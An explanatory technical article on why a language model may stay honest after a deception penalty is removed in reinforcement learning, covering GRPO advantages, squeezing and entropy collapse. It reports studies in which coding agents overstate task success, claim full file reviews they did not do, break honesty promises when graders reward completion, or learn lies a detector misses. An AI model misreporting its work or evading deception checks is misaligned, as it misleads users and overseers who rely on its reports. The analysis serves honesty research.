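# Exploration collapse as an explanation of why honesty outlasts a deception penalty

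## What does it mean for honesty to outlast a penalty?

In reinforcement learning, a language model produces responses, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. If misleading responses score better than truthful ones, this training makes the model more misleading. One remedy is a deception penalty, which lowers the score of every deceptive response. Once the penalty has made the model honest, the model may stay honest even if the developer removes the penalty and continues training. One would expect deception to return, because misleading responses would again score better.

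A model that stays honest after the penalty is removed may have become honest in some lasting way, but its honesty could also result from a lack of sampling. The algorithm can strengthen only the responses that the model gives during training. If the penalty made deceptive responses so rare that none appears afterwards, no deceptive response receives the higher score, and the model stays honest. Its record would then be weak evidence of how it would behave once deception had been tried and rewarded.

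*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures whether a behaviour stops separately from whether it stays stopped. The researchers trained models to misbehave, for instance by following planted hints to wrong answers, then suppressed the behaviour and trained the models further to see whether it came back. The further training used either examples of the original misbehaviour or unrelated reasoning problems. Removing a deception penalty differs from both, because the model gets no examples of deception and training rewards deception only if the model produces some itself.

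*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) comes closer to the puzzle with a mathematical model of an agent that first learns a rule of conduct and then enters an environment that rewards only the task. Each exposure to this environment pushes the agent back towards the task, and the more deeply it learned the rule, the more exposures the reversal takes. Unlike a language model in ordinary reinforcement learning, this agent keeps a count of which action the environment rewards. A change in the reward affects the language model only through the scores of its own responses.

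### An assistant that reports on its own work

Coding assistants are a realistic example. They work unobserved for long stretches, and their final report is often the main account anyone has of what they did. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) annotated 435 such reports from real sessions and found that 37.24% contained at least one claim that the assistant's own records contradicted or failed to support. In a separate set of 339 claims that assistants withdrew or corrected after users challenged them, 69.3% overstated the success of the task. As Yang and colleagues point out, a grader that credits stated success without checking the records will reward the report rather than the work. Such a grader can therefore end up rewarding deception.

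Models can misreport incomplete work even without unusual pressure. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files small enough to read in full. In 67.9% of runs, the model left at least one file untouched. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, it either claimed a complete review or did not mention that it had skipped files. The study tested finished models, so it cannot show that reinforcement learning produced this habit.

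A deceptive response is one that leads the reader to believe something the model has grounds to think false. An assistant that reports a full review after opening only twelve of twenty files has such grounds, because its own log records which files it opened. One that repeats a wrong figure from a faulty tool is only mistaken. Deception in this sense requires less than lying. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, counts a statement as a lie only if the speaker believes it false and intends the listener to accept it. Intentions are hard to observe in a model, so experimenters usually rely on something they can check. Smyth and colleagues compare the report with the transcript of the work and infer nothing about intent.

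Suppose an assistant writes a report after finishing a task, and 5% of its reports are deceptive when training begins. The task grader scores each report as if it were true, giving 1.0 to an honest report and 1.5 to a deceptive one. A second check compares the report with the log and deducts 2.0 if the report is deceptive, leaving it with −0.5. The reward gap, which is the reward for a deceptive response minus the reward for an honest one, is therefore −1.5. Penalty removal means that training continues with the same task reward but without the second check, so the gap becomes +0.5.

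These numbers are invented for illustration, but Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, built a training scheme on rewards with the same structure: 1 for a truthful answer, 2 for a lie that a detector misses and −1 for a lie that it catches.

### How the training learns

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time because it draws each word at random from a set of probabilities. A policy is the model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A rollout is one response sampled from the policy during training and then scored. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) describe the basic training loop in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, which is to sample responses, score them, and adjust the model's parameters to make the higher-scoring ones more likely.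 In the example, each pass through the loop, or training step, uses 256 rollouts. At a deception rate of 5%, about thirteen of them are deceptive.

Training algorithms use the advantage, which is how far a response's reward is above or below the policy's average on that prompt. A positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, so a reward of 1.0 can have either effect depending on the average.

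To estimate the average, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and scores each against the rest:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The 256 rollouts in the example form sixteen groups of sixteen, one group per prompt. While the penalty is in force, a group with one deceptive report and fifteen honest ones has a mean reward of (15 × 1.0 − 0.5) ÷ 16, or about 0.91, and a standard deviation of about 0.36. The deceptive report is 1.41 below the mean, so its advantage is −3.87. Each honest report is 0.09 above the mean, so its advantage is +0.26. After the penalty is removed, the deceptive report in the same group gets +3.87 and each honest report gets −0.26.

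| One deceptive report in a group of 16 | With the penalty | After penalty removal |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of the deceptive report | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Reward of each honest report | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Reward gap | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| Advantage of the deceptive report | −3.87 | +3.87 |
| Advantage of each honest report | +0.26 | −0.26 |

The gap under the penalty is three times as large as the gap without it, but the difference in size does not affect the advantages. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) proves that, for rewards of 0 and 1, the advantages depend only on the share of the group that each kind of response makes up. The same is true of any other two values, because subtracting the mean removes the level of the rewards and dividing by the standard deviation removes their scale. A penalty of 0.6 would therefore produce the same advantages as a penalty of 2.0. Rarer responses do get larger advantages.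 A deceptive report gets an advantage of 3.87 in size when it is alone in its group, compared with 1 when the group is evenly split.

A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) explains. The lone deceptive report would then score −1.41 under the penalty and +0.47 after the penalty is removed, so the size of the gap would affect the score again.

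With or without the division, a group in which every rollout earns the same reward teaches nothing. Every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. For two kinds of response, one of which has probability p, Bay and Yearick give the chance of such a silent group of size G as

p^G + (1 − p)^G

With p at 5% and G at 16, this comes to 44%. Even at the outset, then, about seven of the sixteen groups in a typical step contain only honest reports and carry no information about whether deception pays. (Real reports also differ in quality, so a group silent about honesty could still teach the model something else.)

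Many training runs add a second term, the KL penalty, which is a cost for moving away from a fixed reference model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. The algorithm then maximizes

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

where β sets the strength of the pull. *DeepSeekMath* reports a run with β at 0.04, and Cundy and Gleave use 0.1 by default. The example also takes 0.1 wherever it includes a KL penalty. Some developers do without one: *AgentMath* (2025), which trains models to use tools in mathematics, omits the term in order to leave the model freer to explore.

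The KL penalty pulls the model towards a reference model, usually a copy from before reinforcement learning. In the example, that copy deceives 5% of the time, so the KL penalty resists eliminating deception as well as spreading it. An honest reference would pull the model towards honesty. In the iterative form of GRPO described in *DeepSeekMath*, the current policy becomes the new reference at the start of each round, so a model that became honest in one round would have an honest reference in the next.

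The KL penalty should not be confused with the penalty for deception. Removing the latter leaves the former, if there is one, in place.

### Learning only from what the model tries

In reinforcement learning, exploration means trying unfamiliar behaviour to find out what reward it would earn. A program learning a game can explore deliberately, for instance by seeking out positions it has not seen. Language model training mostly relies on the randomness of sampling instead. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) argues for more deliberate methods, but says it is unclear which older exploration techniques, if any, would scale to modern language models.

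GRPO is on-policy, which means that it learns from responses the current policy has produced. After the penalty is removed, a deceptive report would receive a reward of 1.5, but that reward has no effect on the model until one of its rollouts is deceptive.

Clay and colleagues show how much depends on coverage, the probability that a policy gives to a behaviour before training tries to reinforce it. In a deliberately simple experiment, they rewarded several models for producing one particular film quotation and gave nothing for anything else. Qwen2-7B produced the quotation 3.5% of the time before training and 99.9% of the time after. Qwen3-1.7B started at 0.48% and reached only 10%. The larger Qwen3-8B did not produce it in 10,000 samples before training, or at all afterwards. The reward was the same for all three models, but their coverage differed.

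When Clay and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses, Qwen3-1.7B reached almost 50%, because the model could approach the quotation gradually. This limits how far the result applies to deception. The reporting example is all-or-nothing, with one reward for honesty and one for deception. In practice, a slightly inflated report might earn slightly more than an honest one, and training might then move gradually toward greater deception.

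Other training methods can teach a behaviour that the model rarely produces on its own. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Cundy and Gleave compare with GRPO, learns from a fixed set of paired responses in which one is preferred to the other. If the preferred response is a deceptive report, the model learns from it, however unlikely the model was to write it. He et al. modify GRPO so that some rollouts begin partway through a stored example of misbehaviour, and the model has to continue from a point it would otherwise seldom reach.

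### Three explanations of continued honesty

After the penalty is removed, the developer sees a long run of honest reports, which several different models could have written. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) shows how conditional good behaviour can be. The researchers took a late checkpoint, or saved version, of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities training run without safety training, and trained it on invented documents about what its grader rewards. On a coding task that forced a choice between keeping a promise of honesty and finishing the work, the model broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards task completion, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. An observer who saw only the second condition might have thought the model was trustworthy.

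In philosophy, *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) holds that insincere speech is typically dishonest, but that the mere absence of insincerity does not amount to honesty. A low count of deceptive responses doesn't always indicate honesty either. Cundy and Gleave found that training with a lie detector produced honest models under some conditions and, under others, models whose lies the detector missed.

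- An honest disposition is a tendency to honesty that holds across new prompts, incentives and stakes, beyond the situations trained on. If this is the explanation, the penalty changed how the model behaves in general, and the change remained when the penalty went.

- Exploration collapse is the fall of one behaviour's probability to a level at which training no longer samples it, whereas in entropy collapse the whole policy loses its randomness. If this is the explanation, the assistant goes on reporting honestly because no deceptive report appears among the rollouts to earn the extra 0.5.

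- Deception that the measurement misses is behaviour that still misleads the reader but that the check records as honest. If this is the explanation, honesty did not outlast the penalty at all, because training had only replaced the deception that the check could recognize with deception that it could not.

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same model. An assistant might claim to have read files it never opened so rarely that training no longer samples such claims, yet still describe weak test results misleadingly. It might also have a real tendency toward honesty in ordinary work that fails when the stakes rise. Telling the explanations apart therefore requires tests beyond counting deceptive reports on the training prompts.

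## How does a penalty stop a model from producing deceptive responses?

Under the deception penalty, a lone deceptive report in a group of sixteen gets an advantage of −3.87, and each of the fifteen honest reports gets +0.26. The training algorithm uses these advantages to change the probabilities of responses. Since the probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, any probability that deceptive reports lose goes to other responses, mostly those the model was already likely to write.

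### From a negative advantage to a lower probability

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. Before each token it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities p:

p(v) = exp(z(v)) ÷ sum of exp(z(u)) over all tokens u

Because the softmax divides by a sum over all tokens, a token can become less likely when another token's logit rises, even if its own logit does not change.

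Suppose the model has sampled a token y in a response with advantage A. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, show that a GRPO update changes the logits roughly in proportion to these amounts:

- for the sampled token y: A × (1 − p(y))
- for every other token v: −A × p(v)

When A is negative, the sampled token's logit falls and all the others rise. The likeliest of the others rise most.

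GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. If a deceptive report begins "I reviewed all twenty files", the true words "I reviewed" get the same advantage of −3.87 as the false words that follow. But if all sixteen reports begin with "I reviewed", the pushes on those two words cancel, because the advantages in a group add up to zero. The cancellation is exact only if the reports are equally long. Only the deceptive report continues with "all", so nothing offsets the push against that word. Training can therefore suppress the false claim without anyone marking where it is.

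This numerical example treats the whole report as a single choice among three kinds. The assistant writes a brief honest report 76% of the time, a detailed honest report that lists every skipped file 19% of the time, and a deceptive report 5% of the time. A typical group with one deceptive report also contains twelve brief honest reports and three detailed ones. Because the advantages add up to zero, each kind's logit changes by the sum of its rollouts' advantages multiplied by a step size. The table uses a step size of 0.25, much larger than in real training, so that one update has a visible effect.

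| Kind of report | Probability before | Sum of advantages | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief honest | 76% | +3.10 | +0.77 | 86.9% |
| Detailed honest | 19% | +0.77 | +0.19 | 12.1% |
| Deceptive | 5% | −3.87 | −0.97 | 1.0% |

The deceptive report's probability falls to a fifth of what it was. The detailed honest report also becomes less likely, although all three rollouts that produced it scored above the group's average. Its logit rises, but the brief report's logit rises four times as much because the model had written four times as many brief reports.

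Nearly all of this shift comes from the one penalized rollout. By Jin and colleagues' rule, it contributes 3.87 × 0.76, or 2.94, of the brief report's 3.10. The honest rollouts contribute little because their pushes towards brief and detailed reports largely offset each other.

*CGL* (2026), which studies models that operate graphical interfaces, derives the general form of this update. On average, a response's logit changes by its probability times its advantage, so common responses that score well gain the most. By the same formula, the penalty lowers the logits of deceptive responses less, on average, as deception becomes rare.

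Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability:

H = −(sum of p × ln p over all the options)

Entropy is zero when one option is certain and largest when all options are equally likely. Its maximum for three options is 1.10. In the example, the update lowers entropy from 0.67 to 0.42.

### The squeezing effect

The detailed honest report loses probability through what *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) calls the squeezing effect. When training pushes down one output of a softmax, most of the lost probability goes to the output that was already most likely, and less likely outputs tend to lose probability too. The effect is stronger when the distribution is already concentrated or when the penalized output is already rare.

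Penalizing a rare response has a larger side effect, even though that response has little probability to give up. Suppose a model gives a brief honest report with probability 95%, a detailed honest report with probability 4.9%, and a deceptive report with probability 0.1%, and a single update of strength 1 penalizes the deceptive report. The update can free at most 0.1 percentage points from the deceptive report. But it also raises the brief report's logit by 0.95 and the detailed report's by only 0.05, so the detailed report drops from 4.9% to 2.1%. Almost all of the probability the brief report gains comes from the detailed report, which is also honest.

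Ren and Sutherland tested the effect with DPO, using stored pairs of preferred and rejected responses. They tracked the log-probability of many kinds of response in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Over eight epochs (passes through the data), the log-probability of the text made up of the model's most likely next tokens rose from −113 to −63. Almost every other kind of response they tracked became less likely, eventually including the preferred responses.

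In the same study, paraphrases of rejected responses lost probability faster than paraphrases of preferred ones, though none of these paraphrases appeared in the training data. If the same holds for deception, a penalty on the deceptive reports that the model writes during training will also suppress similar reports that it never writes. This indirect effect would be weaker for very different deceptive reports.

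#### Does squeezing occur in GRPO?

The rejected responses in DPO often come from people or other models, so the model being trained may assign them very low probabilities. GRPO penalizes only responses that the model itself has sampled, and the model seldom samples a response with a probability of 0.1%. GRPO should therefore cause less squeezing.

Some work suggests that penalizing a response can still affect training after the response has become rare. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) derives that a wrong response in a group has more influence on the correct responses if the model assigned it a low probability. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) examines training that reuses old rollouts for many updates, where a response sampled while it was common can be penalized again after it has become rare. It found that excessive suppression of this kind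 preceded training collapse.

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPS* that squeezing can trigger entropy collapse in GRPO. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and regularly measured how often at least one of 128 attempts at a competition problem succeeded. This rate did not rise steadily with training, though it should have if the model had kept finding new solutions. Squeezing could explain this result, but so could repeated reinforcement of successful answers.

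Penalties do not appear to reduce entropy when they are separated from rewards. Jin and colleagues trained one model only on tokens with zero or positive advantages and another only on tokens with zero or negative advantages. Average token entropy started at 0.37, then fell to 0.015 in the first model and rose to 0.88 in the second. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) and *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) also found that training on penalties alone preserves entropy. These results are hard to reconcile with *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026), which holds that negative feedback accelerates an irreversible collapse into low entropy.

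*Beyond the Sampled Token* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the disagreement. Penalizing the most likely token moves probability to the alternatives and flattens the distribution, while penalizing a less likely token raises the top token most and sharpens the distribution. A model often makes mathematical mistakes by following its most likely tokens, so penalties on wrong answers can flatten the distribution overall. Peng and colleagues still found that the distribution sharpened somewhat when they trained on penalties alone, though more slowly than under ordinary GRPO.

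How a penalty affects the model's predictability depends on how often the model deceives at the start. If an assistant deceives 5% of the time, a penalty makes its choice between honesty and deception more predictable from the start. An assistant that deceives 90% of the time would first become less predictable. The entropy of its choice would rise from 0.33 to 0.69 as deception fell to 50%, then drop to 0.06 as deception fell to 1%.

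Penalties can also lower the probability of good responses that resemble bad ones. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren et al., 2025) measured how the probability of correct answers changed after individual GRPO updates. For some correct answers it barely rose, and for others it fell, especially when the wrong answers in the group were nearly right. Setting the negative advantages to zero usually made the probability of correct answers rise more. Penalties were still useful overall, since one model's average performance was 1.3% lower when it was trained without them.

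The honest report "I reviewed nineteen of the twenty files" shares most of its wording with a deceptive one that claims all twenty, so penalizing the deceptive report could also make the honest one less likely. The model might then drift towards vaguer reports that are honest but less useful.

### What drives entropy collapse

The example so far has had only three options, but a real policy makes a choice at every token. Researchers usually report the average entropy of those choices. Verma (2026) computes it in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* by applying the formula above to the probabilities at each position and averaging over the batch. Entropy collapse is a large fall in this average.

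Jin and colleagues studied the causes of exploration collapse by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They varied the number of off-policy updates, the clipping thresholds and the diversity of the training data.

GRPO collects a large batch of rollouts and can split it into several parts, updating the model once on each. After the first update, the remaining rollouts come from a slightly outdated policy, so the later updates are off-policy. Clipping limits how far the model moves on such data. It tracks the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the rollout was sampled. Once an update has moved that ratio past a threshold, by default 20% in either direction, clipping stops the token from contributing to further movement in that direction.

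| What varied | Setting | Final entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Updates per batch | 1 | 0.118 |
| | 2 | 0.023 |
| | 4 | 0.018 |
| Clipping, with 4 updates | Upward limit loosened to 28% | 0.539 |
| | Downward limit loosened to 28% | 0.016 |
| | Downward limit tightened to 12% | 0.047 |
| | No clipping | 0.067 |
| Training data, with 1 update | 2,538 problems chosen at random | 0.104 |
| | 2,538 problems from clusters of similar ones | 0.087 |
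| | 616 problems chosen at random | 0.029 |
| | 616 problems from clusters of similar ones | 0.024 |

More updates per batch made the collapse worse under the default clipping. Smaller and more uniform datasets generally made it worse too, although at 5,031 problems the clustered set ended with slightly higher entropy than the random one.

The upward clipping limit had by far the largest effect. Loosening it lets a rare token in a successful response gain more probability from each batch, which keeps alternatives available. The downward limit applies to penalized tokens. If a deceptive claim has a probability of 5% at the point where honest and deceptive reports diverge, the default limit stops the penalty from directly pushing it below about 4% in that batch. The looser limit would let it fall to about 3.6%. The next batch's limit is relative to the new probability, so clipping slows the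 decline but doesn't stop it.

The experiment that separated rewards from penalties indicates that positive advantages cause most of the collapse. A model samples its likely tokens most often, so those tokens appear most often in successful responses and receive most of the reinforcement. *STARE* (2026) attributes part of the collapse to giving every token in a response the same advantage. Reinforcing an unlikely token raises entropy, but most tokens in a response are likely ones, and reinforcing those lowers it, so entropy falls overall.

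*The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) adds that the KL penalty does little to prevent this. The penalty often keeps tokens from falling far below their probability in the reference model, while positive advantages continue to raise the probability of other tokens. In the reporting example, the KL penalty resists the removal of deception, but it might still allow one honest wording to crowd out the others.

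Entropy collapse can also make deception rarer when no deceptive reports are left to penalize. Suppose a group contains only honest reports of varying quality. If the most common kind is also the best, its logit rises most and every other response loses probability, including deceptive reports that the model didn't sample.

Verma recorded a collapse in entropy, from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, in a model that was learning to answer questions with a search tool. The rollouts in each group became more alike and earned similar rewards, so GRPO had little difference in reward to learn from. Learning stalled, although the reward still looked acceptable. This was a single run and Verma did not measure deception, but it shows how a policy can lose the variety it needs to find another kind of response that would score better.

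### Why entropy is a poor gauge of deception

Entropy collapse, which affects the whole policy, and exploration collapse, which affects one behaviour, can each occur without the other.

An assistant that never deceives can still phrase an honest report in thousands of ways, so its entropy, which measures how varied its token choices are, can stay high. Jin and colleagues' penalty-only model is a partial parallel from mathematics. Its entropy more than doubled during training, while its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 20.4% to 42.7%.

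A policy can also have zero entropy and still be deceptive. For example, a policy with only one possible response to each of 100 prompts has zero entropy even if five of those responses are deceptive and the rest are honest. The penalty would have no direct effect on those five prompts, because all sixteen rollouts in each group would earn the same reward. Only what the model learned from other prompts could change its behaviour there. Entropy collapse can therefore preserve deception if it happens before the penalty has eliminated it.

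Averaging entropy over tokens makes it even less informative. Suppose a 400-token report has an average entropy of 0.3, or 120 in total, and a single token decides whether the report is deceptive, with a 5% probability that it is. That choice contributes about 0.2 to the total. If deception disappeared and nothing else changed, the average would fall from 0.3000 to 0.2995. Jin and colleagues' final entropies differed by about as much (0.1184 and 0.1178) between a model trained on all their data and one trained on a random 10,001 problems.

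*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines entropy over whole responses, so it adds up the uncertainty across the text, while the usual measure averages it. In the same example, the total would fall from 120 to 119.8, which is no easier to notice than the drop in the average.

Entropy also does not depend on which response has which probability, so two very different distributions can have identical entropy, as Peng and colleagues point out. A policy that is honest 95% of the time and deceptive 5% of the time has the same entropy over that choice as one that is honest 5% of the time and deceptive 95%.

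An average over prompts can also hide differences between them. Jin and colleagues measured the model's entropy on the text of the prompts and found that it fell more for competition mathematics, which resembled the training data, than for instruction-following tasks. Low entropy on the training prompts may therefore be a poor guide to how varied the model's behaviour is elsewhere.

Verma advises reading entropy alongside other measurements, because in some runs it stayed high while accuracy moved erratically, and in others it was low during real improvement. In one set of failed runs, the number of search steps the model took per question showed the problem about fifteen training steps before the reward did.

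The corresponding measurement for deception is the share of rollouts that are deceptive. After that share reaches zero, researchers can still give the model the opening of a report and compute the probability of a deceptive continuation. For example, if the log shows that the assistant skipped eight files, they can compute the probability of "all" after "I reviewed". This works even when the probability is far too small for the continuation to appear in a training batch.

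## Why does deception not return as soon as the penalty is removed?

Once the penalty is gone, a deceptive report earns a reward of 1.5 and an honest one earns 1.0, so training favours deception. Deception can still take a long time to return because policy gradient methods change the probability of a rare response slowly, even when the reward for every response is known exactly. In practice the rewards aren't all known, and the higher reward for deception enters the training data only when the model writes a deceptive report.

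### Two responses and an exact gradient

The simplest case has one prompt and two possible responses, one honest and one deceptive. Let p be the probability of the deceptive response and D the reward gap between the two responses. The model has one logit for each response, and softmax turns the logits into p and 1 − p.

Policy gradient methods such as GRPO move the logits in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. Computing the exact gradient is practical only in toy problems, because it requires weighting every possible response by its probability instead of drawing samples. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) show in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* that, with exact gradients, each logit changes at a rate equal to the response's probability times its advantage. *CGL* derives the same rule for the average sampled update.

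The average reward is the honest reward plus pD. The deceptive response therefore differs from the average by (1 − p)D, and its logit changes at rate p(1 − p)D. The honest response differs from the average by −pD and has probability 1 − p, so its logit changes at the opposite rate, −p(1 − p)D. The gap between the two logits is the log-odds of deceiving, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), which changes at rate

2p(1 − p)D

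A KL penalty would add a pull towards the reference model. Under the deception penalty, D is −1.5. The log-odds fall by 0.14 per unit of time when p is 5%, but by only 0.003 when p is 0.1%. A unit of time is the number of updates whose step sizes add up to one, which is 100 updates at a step size of 0.01.

The equation has an exact solution. The quantity 2 ln(o) + o − 1/o, where o is the odds p ÷ (1 − p), changes at the constant rate 2D. It starts at −24.8, when p is 5%. The penalty lowers it by 3 per unit of time, so after 1,000 units it is −3,024.8 and p is about 0.033%. Once the penalty is removed, D is +0.5 and the quantity rises by only 1 per unit, so it takes 3,000 units to return to −24.8.

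Deception returns along the same path it followed as it declined, because D determines only whether deception rises or falls, and how fast. The return takes three times as long as the penalty lasted, because the ratio of the two gaps is 1.5 ÷ 0.5 = 3.

| Probability of deception | Time since the penalty began | Time since penalty removal |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 3,000 |
| 2.1% | 10 | 2,970 |
| 0.32% | 100 | 2,700 |
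| 0.033% | 1,000 | 0 |

For most of its return, deception is too rare to notice. After 2,700 units in which deception has been rewarded more than honesty, fewer than one report in 300 is deceptive. The rate then reaches 5% within another 300 units, 50% about 25 units after that, and 95% after 25 more. A developer who stopped monitoring at 2,700 units would have seen a long period of honesty and missed the rise in deception that soon followed.

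This lag is a form of hysteresis, in which reversing a change in reward does not immediately reverse the change in behaviour. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) reports an example in a game of matching pennies. The learner won by matching its opponent, which played heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. By the time the opponent switched, the learner rarely played tails, and that low probability shrank each update towards tails. This made it slow to switch, even though it saw what both choices would have earned in every round, so the slowness did not come from missing information.

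### A method that moves at constant speed

Natural policy gradient adjusts for how strongly each change in the parameters affects the policy's probabilities. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) shows that for a softmax policy, this adds a multiple of each response's advantage to its logit. The update is no longer multiplied by the response's probability, which slowed the ordinary method.

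In the two-response case, the deceptive response has an advantage of (1 − p)D and the honest one has an advantage of −pD. The difference is D, so the log-odds of deception fall at a constant rate of 1.5 per unit of time under the penalty, however rare deception has become. Ten units of time lower the log-odds by 15 and take p from 5% to about 1.6 in 100 million. Returning to 5% again takes three times as long, 30 units, because the log-odds rise by only 0.5 per unit once the penalty is removed.

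Updating at a constant speed shortens the lag but does not remove it. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* compares softmax policy gradient with Hedge, an algorithm that adds up the past payoffs of every action and updates in the same form as natural policy gradient. Hedge adapted much faster to the switch in matching pennies. But *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) found that Hedge slowed markedly when the payoffs in rock-paper-scissors changed every 3,000 iterations. An algorithm that has accumulated a long record in favour of one action needs a comparable record against it before its behaviour reverses.

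### Waiting for a deceptive rollout

After the penalty is removed, the reward for deception has no effect on real training until the first deceptive rollout, whereas with an exact gradient it would affect training immediately.

If the model deceives with probability p on each rollout, the first deceptive rollout takes 1/p rollouts on average. When p is 1.6 in 100 million, that is about 62 million rollouts, or about 240,000 training steps at 256 rollouts a step, compared with about 12 steps when p is 0.033%. *From Imitation to Reward Discovery* (2026) gives the chance that a behaviour has still not appeared after N rollouts as (1 − p)^N. This formula implies that half of all waits end within about 70% of the average, while one in twenty lasts more than three times the average.

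As long as the model samples only honest rollouts, each one earns 1.0 whether or not the penalty is in force. Training with and without the penalty would therefore use identical data and produce identical models.

For comparison, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a large run of 10,400 steps with 512 rollouts each, about 5.3 million in all. At a deception rate of 1.6 in 100 million, a run of that size would have an 8% chance of containing at least one deceptive response. At a rate of 0.033%, it would contain more than 1,700, even if the rate never rose.

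Deception that requires several unlikely choices can be rarer than any one of those choices. *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) analyses a task in which a model succeeds only if it chooses correctly at each of H steps. If each correct choice has probability ε, success has probability ε^H. Suppose that an assistant can deceive its grader only by claiming a full review, leaving out the list of skipped files and inventing a finding from one of them. If each choice has a 1% probability given the ones before it, the whole deception has a probability of one in a million and takes about 3,900 training steps on average to appear.

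Agarwal and colleagues point out that a gradient can be small because the policy is nearly optimal or because it seldom reaches the situations where a better reward is available. A stable reward of 1.0 and almost no change in the model in a training log could therefore mean either that the policy is optimal or that it is missing a response that would earn more.

#### Sampling also limits the penalty

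The figure of 1.6 in 100 million comes from ten units of exact natural policy gradient. A penalty applied to sampled rollouts would have trouble pushing deception that low, because it too acts directly only on deceptive rollouts. If the probability of deception does fall that low in practice, something else probably contributed, such as entropy collapse, which continues even when every rollout is honest.

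Sampling also affects how abruptly deception returns once the wait ends. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics*, compare ordinary softmax policy gradient with a method that behaves like natural policy gradient when there are two possible responses. To keep its average speed constant, the second method must divide each sampled update by the probability of the response. If the probability of deception were 1.6 in 100 million, this would multiply the effect of a single deceptive rollout by about 62 million, and deception would return in one jump. Morrill and colleagues propose capping such corrections because they make training erratic. In ordinary softmax policy gradient, the correction cancels out, so one rare rollout has only a moderate effect.

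### What one deceptive rollout does in GRPO

Suppose that the wait is over and a group of sixteen contains one deceptive report, while the other fifteen reports all score 1.0. The deceptive report scores 1 + D. Its advantage is +3.87, as in the first example, and the algebra shows why the size of the gap makes no difference:

- The mean reward is 1 + D/16.
- The deceptive report is 15D/16 above the mean, and each honest report is D/16 below it.
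- The standard deviation is D × √15 ÷ 16.
- The advantage of the deceptive report is (15D/16) ÷ (D × √15 ÷ 16) = √15, or about 3.87.

Because D cancels, deception could pay 0.01 more than honesty or 10 more with the same result. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, give the general formula for two rewards, in which each higher-scoring rollout gets an advantage of

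√(number of lower-scoring rollouts ÷ number of higher-scoring rollouts)

They object to this amplification because it also applies to luck. When the other fifteen rollouts fail, a lucky guess on a multiple-choice question gets the same advantage of 3.87 as a correct answer reached by reasoning. Likewise, training pushes an assistant towards deception as strongly when it overstates its work by accident as when it does so systematically.

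The exact advantage depends on how the software calculates it. Some programs calculate the standard deviation by dividing by one less than the group size, as *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) does, which makes the advantage 3.75. Most also add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, adds it to the variance and uses 0.00001 in one set of calculations. With that constant, a gap of 0.5 still gives 3.87, but a gap of 0.01 gives only 2.35, so the gap no longer cancels out when it is very small.

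GRPO gives rarer high-scoring responses larger advantages, but the size of the group limits how large those advantages can be. Mroueh shows that if the advantage were calculated with the true mean and standard deviation, a response with probability p that scores above the rest would have an advantage of √((1 − p) ÷ p). At a probability of 0.033%, this would be about 55. In a group of sixteen, a single deceptive report makes up 6.25% of the sample, so its advantage cannot exceed 3.87.

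#### Why a group of identical rewards gives no signal

If all sixteen reports are honest and score 1.0, every score equals the group average, so the group provides no training signal. Comparing the reports cannot show that a different response would have scored 1.5.

At a deception rate of 0.033%, about one group in 190 contains a deceptive report. At a rate of 1.6 in 100 million, one in 3.9 million does. *DAPO* (2025) introduced a general remedy for uninformative groups: discarding them and sampling until every group in the batch has mixed results. In the two-response case, this would shorten the wait in training steps but not in rollouts. Filling one batch of sixteen mixed groups would take about 48,000 rollouts at the higher deception rate and about a billion at the lower one.

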